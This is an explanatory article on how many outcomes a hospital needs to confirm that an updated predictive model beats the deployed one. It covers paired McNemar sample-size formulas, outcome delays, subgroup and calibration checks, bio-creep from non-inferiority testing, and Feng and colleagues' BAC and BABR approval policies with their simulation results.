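# Monitoring sample size and the approval of updates to deployed predictive models

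## Updating a predictive model that is already in use

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, to estimate something unknown, such as whether that patient will need intensive care. Developers usually update a model after people start using it. They retrain it on newer records, add inputs or rebuild it, and each time someone has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. Much of the evidence for that decision comes from outcomes, meaning what happened to the cases after the model made its predictions. Machine-learning researchers also call outcomes "labels".

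Outcomes accumulate slowly, and improvements to a deployed model are often small. Confirming an improvement half as large takes about four times as many outcomes. An organisation with a small improvement therefore has to wait longer, accept weaker evidence, combine several changes into a larger improvement, or learn more from each outcome.

Much of the research on this trade-off concerns medical software, so suppose a hospital uses a model that predicts, yes or no, whether each patient will deteriorate seriously. The hospital learns the outcomes of 500 more patients each month. The model's developers have built a new version that gives a different answer from the old one for 10% of patients.

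### One round of the cycle

The current version is the model in use, and a candidate is a model that might replace it. *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2021) describes updating as a three-stage loop, taken from a 2019 discussion paper by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The developer proposes a candidate, an approval rule is applied to the available candidates, and a new batch of outcomes arrives.

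At the hospital, the developers finish a candidate on 1 January and freeze it, meaning that nobody may alter it afterward. Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, also freezes every candidate that enters the pool. If the developers changed the candidate during January, the outcomes collected before the change would be evidence about a model that no longer existed. Staff keep using the current version while the candidate makes predictions in the background, where nobody acts on them.

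The month is one monitoring round, a fixed period whose outcomes the hospital collects and then uses to judge candidates. When it ends, the hospital scores both versions on the same 500 patients. The versions agree on about 450 of them, so they are both right or both wrong, and only the other 50 affect the comparison. Because the question has only two answers, exactly one version is right about each of those 50. Suppose the candidate is right on 30 and the current version on 20. The candidate has then classified ten more of the 500 patients correctly, an observed gain of 2 percentage points. Its true gain, the improvement it would show over an unlimited number of similar patients, could be larger or zero.

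An approval rule uses the count to determine whether the candidate is approved. If it is, the candidate becomes the current version on 1 February. Otherwise, the old version stays in use, and the candidate either waits for another month of outcomes or lapses. Feng and colleagues give every candidate a maximum waiting time. The preprint of their paper, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, reports simulations that mostly used 200, 300 or 650 new outcomes a round, with candidates lapsing after three to ten rounds. The hospital's 500 a month is of the same order of magnitude.

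Feng and colleagues test a candidate model only on outcomes collected after the developer has proposed it, because the developer can train on any earlier outcomes and a model tends to score too well on its own training data. In February, for example, developers may train their next candidate on January's outcomes but not use those outcomes to test it. Each new candidate therefore starts with no evidence of how well it performs. The FDA, describing its research on the problem, acknowledges that a new dataset for each modification may not be practical when most changes are minor or come in quick succession.

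### Why developers update, and how an update can do harm

The most obvious reason to update a model is to train it on more data. A developer often has to build the first version from a limited dataset, and only deployment supplies records from the full range of patients. Another reason is to add new inputs. For example, a hospital may begin to feed laboratory results into a model that previously used only age and vital signs. A third reason is drift, the change over time in the cases, the outcomes or the relation between them. Feng notes that a locked model can lose accuracy as clinical practice and the patient population change, so keeping the old version is also risky.

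Some updates have little to do with accuracy. A manufacturer may want a version that is cheaper to run or easier to explain. Feng and colleagues also note that drug and device companies have changed products for less admirable reasons, such as extending a patent, selling a supposedly improved version, or making it harder for competitors to catch up.

Well-intentioned updates can also make a model worse. Simplifying the model may discard useful information. Repeated retraining may overfit the model to the training records, and those records may no longer resemble future patients.

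An update can also improve a model's overall performance while failing a particular group. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) studied 78,475 emergency department visits, using a model that predicted hospital admission three hours after arrival. They compared an update that added laboratory results with plain retraining on the old inputs, and had each version flag the 20% of visits it ranked highest. The updated model flagged 38.4% of all patients who were later admitted, compared with 35.9% for the retrained model. Among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, it flagged 4.2%, compared with 18.8%. The updated model had learned that untested patients are probably at lower risk, which is true on average but doesn't help a sick patient still waiting for a test. Results at a second hospital were nearly the same. An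 approval rule based only on overall performance would have passed this update. Siddappa and colleagues also tried separate alert thresholds for patients with and without results, which removed nearly all of the loss with almost no drawback.

*Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, an article on the ethics of such systems, describes "the update problem" as a dilemma for regulators, because models that may change can expose patients to risks that develop after approval, while locked models lose much of the benefit of updating.

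### Where outcomes come from

How hard an update is to judge depends a good deal on how the outcomes arrive. Feng and colleagues discuss three real devices, from the easiest case to the hardest.

The easiest case is a blood analyser from Sight Diagnostics, which photographs a blood sample and estimates the complete blood count. The outcome is a reference measurement of the same quantities, so checking an estimate doesn't require following the patient for months. The difficulty is that a blood count consists of several numbers, and a candidate update may estimate some more accurately and others less accurately.

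ContaCT, a stroke detector, checks CT images of the brain for a blocked large vessel and alerts a specialist when it finds a possible blockage. Its manufacturer tested it against the readings of neuro-radiologists. Sensitivity, the share of true blockages that it detected, was 87%, and specificity, the share of unblocked cases that it did not flag, was 89%. Hospitals have plenty of images, but an expert must read each one to provide an outcome, so expert time limits the number of outcomes available.

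The hardest case is a blood test from the company GRAIL that looks for traces of many cancers at once. In the study that Feng and colleagues describe, the reference is a doctor's diagnosis of cancer within 30 months. The outcome delay, written *L*, is the time between making a prediction and learning its outcome. If *L* is 30 months, a developer who froze a candidate every month would have thirty waiting before the first patients' results were complete. The reference is also imperfect because doctors differ in what they diagnose, some patients never receive a definite answer, and a positive test result leads to examinations people would not otherwise have had.

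GRAIL has since faced the update problem. The FDA regards the company's present test as a completely different product from the one in its two large studies, as ABC News reported in *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026). The company ran the new version on frozen blood it had kept from the participants. This let it evaluate the new version on patients whose outcomes it was already collecting, without recruiting a new population and restarting follow-up. The follow-up was still short. According to Patient Care Online (2026), the application relied on 25,490 participants in an American study with one year of follow-up and on the first screening round of a British trial. An FDA advisory panel endorsed the test in September 2026, as ABC News reported in *FDA panel endorses first-of-a-kind cancer blood test from Grail* (2026).

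With *L* at three months, the hospital still learns 500 outcomes a month, but for patients seen three months earlier. If a candidate must be evaluated on patients seen after 1 January, its first full month of outcomes is available only at the end of April.

When the event is rare, far fewer outcomes help to compare the versions. In the emergency department that Siddappa and colleagues studied, 2.3% of visits ended in intensive care or death. At that rate, the hospital's 500 monthly outcomes would include 11 or 12 such patients. If the two versions disagreed on a tenth of them, only about one patient a month would help show which version was more sensitive. Large datasets can have the same problem. When Siddappa and colleagues repeated one analysis with the visits in chronological order, the test period included only five critically ill patients without laboratory results, and they called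 the estimate fragile.

Predictions can also change the outcomes used to evaluate the model. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient recovers, the record shows no deterioration after the alert, so a correct prediction counts as an error. Feng and colleagues analyze only software whose predictions do not change the observed outcome, and the hospital example relies on the same assumption.

### What an approval test decides

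In January the candidate won 30 of the 50 disagreements. Whether that is enough depends on what the hospital wants to establish. A test of superiority checks whether the candidate is truly better than the current version. It assumes at first that the two are equally good, so each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. Fifty tosses give 30 or more heads about one time in ten. Many hospitals would find that evidence too weak. To keep the chance of error to at most 5%, a hospital would have to require at least 32 wins out of 50, so the January candidate fails the test.

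Approving a candidate that does not meet the stated standard is a false approval. With the threshold at 32, a candidate no better than the current version still gets through in about 3% of months, by luck. (This figure and those that follow take every month to have exactly 50 disagreements.)

A strict threshold also rejects good candidates. Power is the probability that a test approves a candidate with a true gain of a given size. A candidate with a true gain of 2 points wins 30 of 50 disagreements on average, and the hospital's test requires 32, so its power for that gain is roughly 34%. For a gain of 4 points, it is about 86%. The January candidate was refused, but it may well be a real improvement that one month of outcomes was too little data to confirm.

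Sometimes the hospital would accept a candidate that is slightly less accurate than the current version, for example because it might do without an expensive laboratory test. A test of non-inferiority asks whether any loss is smaller than a limit fixed in advance, the non-inferiority margin, written *ε*. Feng and colleagues set it at 5 percentage points in their simulations, for both sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the hospital applies the same margin to overall accuracy. A candidate exactly 5 points worse than the current version would win 12 or 13 of the 50 disagreements on average and would reach 19 in fewer than 3% of months, so the rule can approve any candidate that wins 19 or more. A candidate as good as the current version passes about 97% of the time. But a candidate with 20 wins and 30 losses also passes, although it made ten more errors than the version it replaces. If its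 true loss is 4 points, the approval does not count as false, because the hospital has accepted losses of that size. A series of such approvals can gradually make a model worse, a process known as bio-creep.

For devices with several measures of quality, such as the blood analyser, Feng and colleagues combine the two kinds of test by requiring a candidate to be non-inferior on every measure and superior on at least one. A stroke detector could then gain sensitivity and lose some specificity, as long as the loss stayed within the margin.

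The hospital must still decide what to do with a candidate that is probably a little better but has not been proved so. Feng bases the choice on optimism about the developer, with quick approval if its changes usually help and thorough evaluation if they rarely do. In practice, people disagree more widely, and four views recur. The first is that the hospital should prove every update before adopting it, however long the outcomes take, because unproved changes can add up to a worse model. The second is that it should update often on weaker evidence, because patients lose out every month that a better version sits unused. The third is that it should make fewer, larger updates, combining small changes until the total gain is big enough for the available outcomes to confirm. The fourth is that it should keep both the standard of proof and the pace of updates, and work on getting more information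 from each outcome.

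## How many outcomes it takes to confirm a small gain

One month provided too few outcomes to show whether the January candidate was better. The number needed depends mainly on the candidate's true gain, *δ*, and the disagreement rate, *ψ*, which is the share of patients for whom the two versions give different answers.

### Scoring both versions on the same patients

Suppose the hospital gives each patient a score of +1 if only the candidate was right, −1 if only the current version was right, and 0 if the versions agreed. The average score is the observed gain. In January, thirty patients scored +1, twenty scored −1 and 450 scored 0, for an average of 0.02, or 2 percentage points.

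This average varies by chance from month to month, and its variance measures how much. The variance of one patient's score is the average of the squared scores minus the square of the average score. A squared score is 1 when the versions disagree and 0 when they agree, so the average squared score is *ψ*. The average score is *δ*, so one patient's score has a variance of *ψ* − *δ*², and the average over *n* patients has a variance of (*ψ* − *δ*²)/*n*. With *ψ* at 0.10 and *δ* at 0.02, *ψ* − *δ*² is 0.0996. The expression does not include the accuracy of each version, so two versions that are each right about 90% of the time are as hard to tell apart as two that are each right about 70% of the time, provided they disagree equally often.

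Suppose the hospital instead ran the current version on one group of patients and the candidate on another, and the versions were 80% and 82% accurate. A yes-or-no result with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and the variances of two separate groups add up to 0.16 + 0.1476 = 0.3076, about three times the paired figure. Each patient also tests only one version, so the hospital would need about six times as many patients in total, roughly 9,500 instead of 1,544, to confirm a gain of 2 points. The extra noise comes from differences between the groups, since one may happen to contain more patients who are hard to classify. When both versions score the same patients, a hard patient is usually hard for both and the effect cancels out.

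Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) make the same point about language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They test whether a compressed model answers questions less accurately than the original. In their typical case, each version gets about half the questions right, and on about 10% of the questions only one of the two is right. Treating the two accuracy figures as independent then overstates the variance of their difference about fivefold.

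Kübler and colleagues also calculate what happens when a tester leaves out the patients for whom the two models agree. In January's data, the observed gain rises from 2 points to 20 (ten of the remaining 50 patients), and the standard error, the typical size of the random error, rises from 1.4 points to 14. Because the ratio between them does not change, an organisation that pays for each outcome may want to look up outcomes only for the patients on whom the models disagree.

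*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* (Stark, Hesse and colleagues, 2022) recommends the paired design for comparing two diagnostic tests wherever it is technically feasible and ethical. A comparison of two software models usually meets both conditions, because the candidate can run in the background without any extra procedure for the patient.

### The sample-size formula

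The coin-toss comparison that the hospital used in January is a form of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. In 1987 R. J. Connor published a formula for the number of cases the test needs:

n = (z_α√ψ + z_β√(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

The term z_α controls false approvals. If the candidate is no better than the current version, the observed gain varies around zero with a standard error of √(ψ/n). The hospital approves the candidate only if the observed gain exceeds z_α standard errors. It sets z_α at 1.645 to hold false approvals to 5%.

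The term z_β sets the power. For a candidate with a true gain of *δ*, observed gains vary around *δ* with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/n). 80% of them lie above a point 0.842 standard errors below *δ*, so z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. The formula gives the number of outcomes at which that point equals the approval threshold.

For a gain of 2 points at the hospital, *n* is 1,544 patients. The two versions disagree on about 154 of them, and the candidate has to be right on about 20 more patients than the deployed version to pass. If the true gain is 2 points, the candidate is right on about 31 more on average, and it passes four times in five.

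Because *δ*² is tiny next to *ψ*, a shorter version is nearly exact:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)²ψ / δ²

With the hospital's standards, the number of outcomes needed is 6.18 × ψ/δ². Because the gain δ is squared in the denominator, confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Model Deployment* (McClendon, Venkatesh and Morinelli, 2025) gives a formula of the same form for testing newly trained models, with a general variance σ² in place of the paired version's ψ.

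The full formula gives 384 outcomes for a gain of 4 points, 1,544 for 2 points, 6,181 for 1 point and about 24,700 for half a point. The hospital would need more than four years to collect 24,700 outcomes. These counts were calculated for the example hospital and do not come from a published study. According to the manual for SAS's statistics software, Connor's formula is slightly conservative, meaning that it tends to overestimate the number of cases needed. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to plan canary releases, in which a new model first handles only part of the live traffic.

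If the hospital set a stricter standard, allowing false approvals only 2.5% of the time and requiring 90% power, it would need about 70% more outcomes to confirm any given gain, or roughly 10,500 for a gain of 1 point.

The formula can also be solved for the smallest detectable gain, which is the smallest true gain that a given number of outcomes will confirm with 80% power. This gain is about 2.49 × √(ψ/n). The hospital's smallest detectable gain is 3.5 points with one month of outcomes, 2.0 points with three months, and 1.0 point with a year.

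Connor's formula gives about 41% power for a 2-point gain after one month, but January's test had only 34%. Wins are counted in whole numbers, which made January's threshold stricter than the 5% limit required. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions of the test and finds that the exact version, which January's test used, has considerably less power than the standard one. The mid-*p* variant needs at most about three more pairs than the standard test, so the hospital could recover most of the lost power by switching to it.

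### How the disagreement rate changes the count

For a fixed gain, the number of outcomes needed rises in proportion to the rate at which the two versions disagree. Confirming a gain of 2 points takes about 770 outcomes if the versions disagree on 5% of patients and about 3,090 if they disagree on 20%. Only disagreements carry information, but at 20% many more of the candidate's wins and losses cancel each other out, while its lead is still 2 points. A small adjustment that corrects a few errors and changes little else is therefore easier to confirm than a complete rebuild with the same net gain.

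The hospital can measure *ψ* before any outcome arrives, because it only has to compare the two versions' predictions. It can then work out how long a test will take before committing to one.

When Kübler and colleagues ran the same language model twice, 1.3% of the answers changed between right and wrong because of small numerical errors in the computation. Most compressed versions differed from the original on 3% to 13% of questions. In one case, where the disagreement rate was 4.2%, they confirmed a loss of only 0.3 points, but they had 20,282 test questions with known answers. The hospital would need more than three years to collect that many outcomes.

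### From outcomes to months

The hospital judges candidates at the end of each monthly round, so it rounds the number of months up. It then adds the outcome delay, *L*, just once, because it keeps seeing new patients while it waits for earlier outcomes.

| True gain | Outcomes needed | Monthly rounds | Total wait, 30-day outcome | Total wait, 12-month outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 384 | 1 | 2 months | 13 months |
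| 2 points | 1,544 | 4 | 5 months | 16 months |
| 1 point | 6,181 | 13 | 14 months | 25 months |

Waiting for a 30-day outcome, such as readmission to hospital within a month of discharge, adds little to the time needed to approve an update. If the outcome takes 12 months, as with one-year survival, waiting for it accounts for most of the delay in approving large gains. A candidate with a 4-point gain needs only one month's patients, but the hospital cannot approve it for more than a year because it must wait for their outcomes. A 1-point gain takes a long time to confirm even if every outcome is known immediately.

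McClendon and colleagues list this delay among the practical problems of testing models in use, particularly where few cases arrive, and note that a larger sample gives more confidence but slows the response to changes in the data. The table's figures are for a single test at the end of the wait. A hospital that tests several times has to divide its allowed error rate among the tests, which raises z_α and lengthens each wait.

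### Rare events

The hospital may care more about sensitivity than overall accuracy. If a tenth of its patients deteriorate, a model that never raises an alert is still 90% accurate. Only patients who deteriorate provide evidence about whether the candidate has better sensitivity.

Stark and colleagues describe the usual calculation, in which researchers work out how many patients with the disease they need, then divide by the share of patients who have it. Suppose that 10% of the hospital's patients deteriorate and that the versions disagree on 10% of those who do. Confirming a 1-point gain in sensitivity then takes 6,181 patients who deteriorate, or about 61,800 patients overall. At 500 patients a month, collecting them takes more than ten years. A 2-point gain takes 31 months and a 4-point gain eight months. At the 2.3% event rate in the emergency department that Siddappa and colleagues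 studied, a 1-point gain would take nearly 45 years.

Specificity is much easier to measure, because 90% of the patients count toward it. If the versions also disagree on 10% of the patients who do not deteriorate, the hospital can confirm a 1-point gain in specificity in 14 months. To have about 80% power to confirm gains in both sensitivity and specificity, it needs 90% power for each test instead of the usual 80%, if the two results are independent. That increase takes nearly 40% more outcomes.

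The disagreement rate among patients with the event is also harder to know in advance, because the hospital first has to learn who those patients are. This rate can greatly affect the number of patients needed. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) discusses a study of whether an additional scan would raise sensitivity for pancreatic cancer from 81% to 90%. The study needed 186 patients if the new procedure found every cancer the old one found, and 598 if the two procedures never missed the same cancer.

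The researchers therefore planned to check the overlap partway through. After 187 participants, the procedures had given different results for only six of the 82 patients with cancer. Putting the observed overlap straight into the formula reduced the requirement to 242 patients. McCray and colleagues warn against this shortcut because an estimate from so few patients is uncertain, and they propose a method that accounts for this uncertainty. The hospital could revise its plan in the same way after a few months. In Stark and colleagues' simulations, such revisions did not increase false positives, as long as the analysts used only the event rate and the overlap and did not look at which test was ahead.

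### Ranking and calibration

Many models produce a risk estimate instead of a yes or no, and researchers often judge them by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who has the event than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

*powerROC* (Grolleau, Tibshirani and Chen, 2025) provides a free tool for calculating how many patients are needed to compare two AUROCs. Users can upload a small pilot dataset with outcomes and both models' predictions. The program draws many simulated datasets of a chosen size from it, runs a standard paired test on each, and reports the power, which is the share of tests that find a difference.

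In the example, the researchers compared two models that predict death among intensive-care patients, and assumed that 20% of the patients die. With pilot data, in which the models had AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80, the program gave a minimum of 590 patients. Without pilot data, they assumed AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.78, and the minimum was 770. The second case needed more patients despite its larger difference in AUROC because, as with *ψ*, the count depends on how similar the two models' predictions are. A rough calculation suggests that 590 patients are enough only if random errors in the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of about 0.95. An update that changes the ranking of patients enough to lower that correlation would need a larger sample. If 10% of patients had the event instead of 20%, the minimum would rise from 590 to about 1,050, or three of the hospital's monthly rounds.

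These counts are lower than those for sensitivity because AUROC uses the full ranking of patients, while a yes-or-no comparison uses only the patients whose answer changed. But a better ranking does not guarantee better decisions at the hospital's alert threshold.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between estimated risks and actual frequencies. A new version that halved every risk estimate would rank patients in the same order and have the same AUROC, but its estimates would be badly wrong.

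Measuring calibration takes many outcomes. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated small studies of a well-calibrated model that predicts deterioration in patients with covid-19. With 100 patients per study, the observed risk in the lowest-risk group ranged from about 0 to 30%, although the model had predicted 5% or less. They calculated that an adequate study would need at least 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. Measuring AUROC alone would have needed 347 patients.

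The 949 patients give a 95% confidence interval 0.3 wide for the calibration slope, which equals 1 when the spread of the estimated risks is right. An interval that wide is precise enough to detect a badly calibrated model, but not to distinguish a slope of 0.95 from 1. Narrowing it to 0.2 requires 2,137 patients. In the covid-19 example, 43% of patients deteriorated. If only 10% had, the hospital would need nine months to observe 408 events.

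### Subgroups

Suppose a tenth of the hospital's patients belong to a group the hospital wants to check separately. The group provides 50 outcomes a month, so confirming a 4-point change in the model's accuracy for the group takes eight months. Only about five of those 50 patients deteriorate, so confirming a 4-point change in sensitivity takes more than six years.

Even serious harm can take a long time to confirm. The update that Siddappa and colleagues studied cut sensitivity by 14.6 percentage points among patients without laboratory results. If the two versions disagreed on 20% of the patients in this group who had the event, the hospital would need about 56 patients with the event to confirm the drop, and collecting that many would take a year.

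A subgroup check that finds no difference may therefore be only weak evidence that none exists. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) used synthetic data to test a procedure for finding unequal performance between patient groups. They note that the printed output for a clean result looks the same whether the groups do not differ, the auditors looked at the wrong features, or the group was too small.

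*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group that is too small to support a conclusion as unresolved, and publishing the smallest detectable effect next to the observed difference. If an organisation suspects harm in such a group, the paper recommends examining how the model makes decisions and which features it uses. In the emergency department, for example, a reviewer could have checked how a missing laboratory result affected a patient's estimated risk without waiting for outcomes.

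### What a failed test means

A candidate can fail even if it is better than the current version. *Replication of null results* calls it a widespread misconception that failure shows there is no improvement, and points out that a negative result becomes more ambiguous as the test's power falls.

A candidate with a true gain of 1 point would fail January's test about 87% of the time, and a candidate with no gain would fail about 97% of the time. Suppose half of the hospital's candidates have a 1-point gain and the other half have none. After a candidate fails the one-month test, the chance that it has the gain falls only from 50% to 47%. If it fails a test with 6,181 outcomes, the chance falls to about 17%.

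A confidence interval shows this more clearly than a pass-or-fail verdict. For January's observed gain of 2 points, the 90% interval runs from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 4.3 points. The hospital cannot rule out either a slight loss or a gain twice as large as the one it saw.

Showing that a candidate is not meaningfully better requires a different test. *Replication of null results* recommends methods designed for this, such as equivalence tests, which check whether a difference lies within a range chosen in advance. The hospital could, for example, try to show that the true gain is less than 1 point. If the candidate is no better, the hospital needs about 6,180 outcomes for an 80% chance of showing this, practically the same number it needs to confirm a 1-point gain.

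## The case for proof before every update

People who want proof before every update think a hospital should not lower its standard of proof, even if it has to wait more than a year to confirm a 1-point gain. Their first reason is that updates are easy to propose. A drug company may spend years preparing a new compound for a trial, but a developer can retrain a model overnight and submit the result every month. Each submission gives a bad version another chance to be approved by luck.

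At the hospital, a candidate no better than the current version passes the one-month test of superiority about 3% of the time. If the developers submit such a candidate every month, the chance that at least one passes is about 33% within a year and 70% within three years. These approvals do little harm by themselves, because the new version is as accurate as the old one. A candidate that is truly 1 point worse passes the same test only about once in 190 attempts.

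The danger is much greater if the hospital tolerates small losses. Under its non-inferiority rule, with the 5-point margin, a candidate 2 points worse than the current version passes about two times in three. If the developers submit one every month, each 2 points worse than the version then in use, the hospital approves about eight in a year. The model loses about 16 points of accuracy, although every approval meets the stated standard.

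Collecting more outcomes would speed up the decline. With three months of outcomes for each candidate, about 98% of candidates with a 2-point loss would pass, because the hospital could be surer that the loss was smaller than 5 points. (These figures are calculations for the example hospital. A real developer would presumably submit some good versions too.)

### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers encountered this kind of decline, known as bio-creep, before software developers did. When an effective drug exists, doctors often cannot ethically give seriously ill patients a placebo, so researchers instead compare the new drug with the standard one and try to show that it is not much worse. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) point out in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* that doctors may then accept a new therapy that is slightly less effective than the standard. If it becomes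 the new standard, the next drug is compared with a weaker treatment.

Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, gives an example in which the standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients. With a non-inferiority margin of 15 percentage points, a trial of 300 patients has a 90% chance of approving an equally good new drug. But a new drug can pass with an observed cure rate 5.9 points below the standard's, and one with a true cure rate 10 points lower passes 18% of the time. That drug would leave 30% of patients uncured instead of 20%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points more than doubles the size of the trial, to 672 patients.

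Fleming illustrates a chain of trials with antifungal drugs for patients with fever and a low white-cell count. Regulators approved the original drug in the 1970s based on trials with fewer than 100 patients, which gave no reliable evidence of benefit. A second drug then matched the original, each with a 49% success rate. A third, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, against 30.1% for the second drug, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from a loss of 12 points to a loss of 0.1 points. An FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate in 2001. Voriconazole would have passed under a margin of 15 points, and a fourth drug could then have passed by coming within 15 points of voriconazole.

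Fleming also points to ear infections, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis. The FDA approved more than a dozen antibiotics for each after generations of non-inferiority trials, and some of these drugs may not help patients at all. Fleming does not measure how much any class of drugs declined, so the drug literature gives better evidence of the mechanism than of the size of the decline.

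Larger drug trials do not solve the problem either. Fleming describes a trial designed to check that the painkiller celecoxib did not raise the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by a third or more. With about twice the planned number of these events, the trial could have shown that celecoxib was worse than the comparison drug but still non-inferior to it.

The speed of bio-creep depends on how good the new treatments are and on which older treatment each one has to match. A drug trial needs another group of patients for every older drug it includes. A hospital can run all the earlier versions of its model on the same patients with little extra work, so it can guard against bio-creep by comparing each update with all of them, which drug researchers usually can't do.

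### Which earlier version a candidate has to match

Feng and colleagues applied the idea of bio-creep to medical software. They consider the risk greater for software than for drugs, because software is quick and easy to change. The developer can also see the monitoring outcomes and the earlier decisions before designing the next candidate.

Their rule for an acceptable update compares a candidate with a reference version. With m_k as the true value of measure k, such as sensitivity, it sets two conditions:

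m_k(candidate) ≥ m_k(reference) − ε for every measure k

m_k(candidate) > m_k(reference) for at least one measure k

The margin can differ from one measure to another. With *ε* at zero, a candidate may not lose anything on any measure.

A series of acceptable updates can lead to an unacceptable model. Suppose a model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%, and the margin is 5 points. One update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but sensitivity and specificity are both down to 78.75% after these two updates, and to 75% after eight such updates.

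Feng and colleagues compare six policies for deciding which candidates to approve. The organisation approves every candidate under Blind and keeps the original version forever under Fixed. It tests each candidate against the original version under Baseline and against the current version under Reset. Each test allows a 5% chance of error.

Reset allows bio-creep because the reference moves with every approval. Baseline prevents a long decline below the original model, but it can allow an update to erase later gains. If earlier updates have raised sensitivity and specificity from 70% to 80%, a candidate at 72% on both still beats the original and can pass.

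The other two policies, BAC and BABR, require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. BAC stands for "bad approval count". An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version, so the definition covers both versions that pass a test by chance and small tolerated losses that add up over many updates.

### How to test a candidate more than once

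Under these policies, the organisation checks a candidate's results after each round until the candidate passes or reaches its maximum waiting time. Repeated checks make it more likely that a candidate no better than the deployed model will pass, because it has several chances to be ahead by luck. If the hospital used the usual 5% threshold at each of five monthly checks, such a candidate would pass about 13% of the time.

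A group-sequential test raises the threshold so that the total risk across all looks stays at the chosen level. Feng and colleagues use S. J. Pocock's 1977 design, which has roughly the same threshold at each look. For five looks and a total risk of 5%, the candidate has to lead by about 2.12 standard errors instead of 1.645. In the hospital's first month, that means winning 33 of the 50 disagreements instead of 32. In return, a candidate with a large gain can go into use after one month, and one with a smaller gain can be tested four more times.

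A candidate also has to pass comparisons with several earlier versions, which BAC runs in a fixed order from oldest to newest, stopping at the first failure. This procedure, called gate-keeping, lets every comparison use the candidate's full error allowance. Suppose the candidate is acceptable compared with the two oldest versions but not with the third. BAC can wrongly approve it only if it passes the third comparison by chance, and the probability of that is at most the allowance for one test, however many comparisons follow.

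The order has to include versions that may go into use while the candidate waits. For example, the January and February candidates might both be waiting when the hospital approves January's in March. If the test plan for February's candidate included only the original version, the hospital would have no planned comparison with the new current version and could not approve February's candidate. BAC therefore also plans comparisons with the other waiting candidates.

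### How to spend an error budget and earn it back

Each candidate needs an error allowance, which comes from a shared error budget that statisticians call alpha-wealth. In their simulations, Feng and colleagues set the BAC budget at 0.2 over a window, *W*, of 15 rounds, which limits the expected number of bad approvals in any such window to at most 0.2. A candidate uses part of the budget when its tests begin, and the policy gets that part back when the candidate's last possible test drops out of the window.

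If the hospital submits one candidate a month and divides the budget evenly, each candidate gets an allowance of about 1.3%. The hospital then needs about 50% more outcomes than it would at 5%. For a single test of a 2-point gain, the number rises from 1,544 to about 2,340, which takes five monthly rounds instead of four.

The window determines how long the protection lasts. With an infinite window, the hospital would never recover the budget it used, and later candidates would have almost no chance of approval, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death". With a window of one round, the policy would limit errors within each round but let them accumulate over the years. Even the 15-round window permits an expected total of about 1.6 bad approvals over ten years of monthly rounds.

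BABR, short for "bad approval and benchmark ratios", allows more bad approvals when the organisation improves the model. A version becomes a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. BABR limits the ratio of the expected number of bad approvals in the window to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. If the limit is 0.2, an organisation that expects no new benchmarks is allowed 0.2 expected bad approvals, and one that expects four is allowed 1.0. The policy puts a similar limit on false benchmarks.

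This is a form of alpha-investing. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* describes the general method, in which each test uses some alpha-wealth and each success restores some. As long as successes keep coming, testing can continue indefinitely without the allowance for each test shrinking toward zero. The method allows more errors in total when more true discoveries offset them.

Feng and colleagues reward benchmarks rather than approvals because a developer could easily inflate the number of approvals. Two versions can each be acceptable compared with the other, for example if one has slightly better sensitivity and the other slightly better specificity. A developer could alternate between them and earn budget each time. Rewarding benchmarks prevents this because neither version could keep proving itself superior to the other.

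Methods that limit the chance of making even one error can also recover some of their error budget. In *Asymptotic online FWER control for dependent test statistics*, a successful test frees its share of the budget for later tests.

### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, using a yes-or-no model and the 5-point margin. The table shows sensitivity at the end of the simulation or averaged over all its rounds. The average matters because each patient's prediction comes from whichever version is in use at the time.

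| Policy | Gradual decline, final | Rise and fall, final | Retraining, final | Retraining, average | Large gains, final | Large gains, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | not shown | 0.711 | 0.958 | 0.922 | 0.803 | 0.790 |
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.574 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.958 | 0.845 | 0.803 | 0.779 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.956 | 0.840 | 0.802 | 0.771 |
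| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.825 | 0.801 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.954 | 0.825 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

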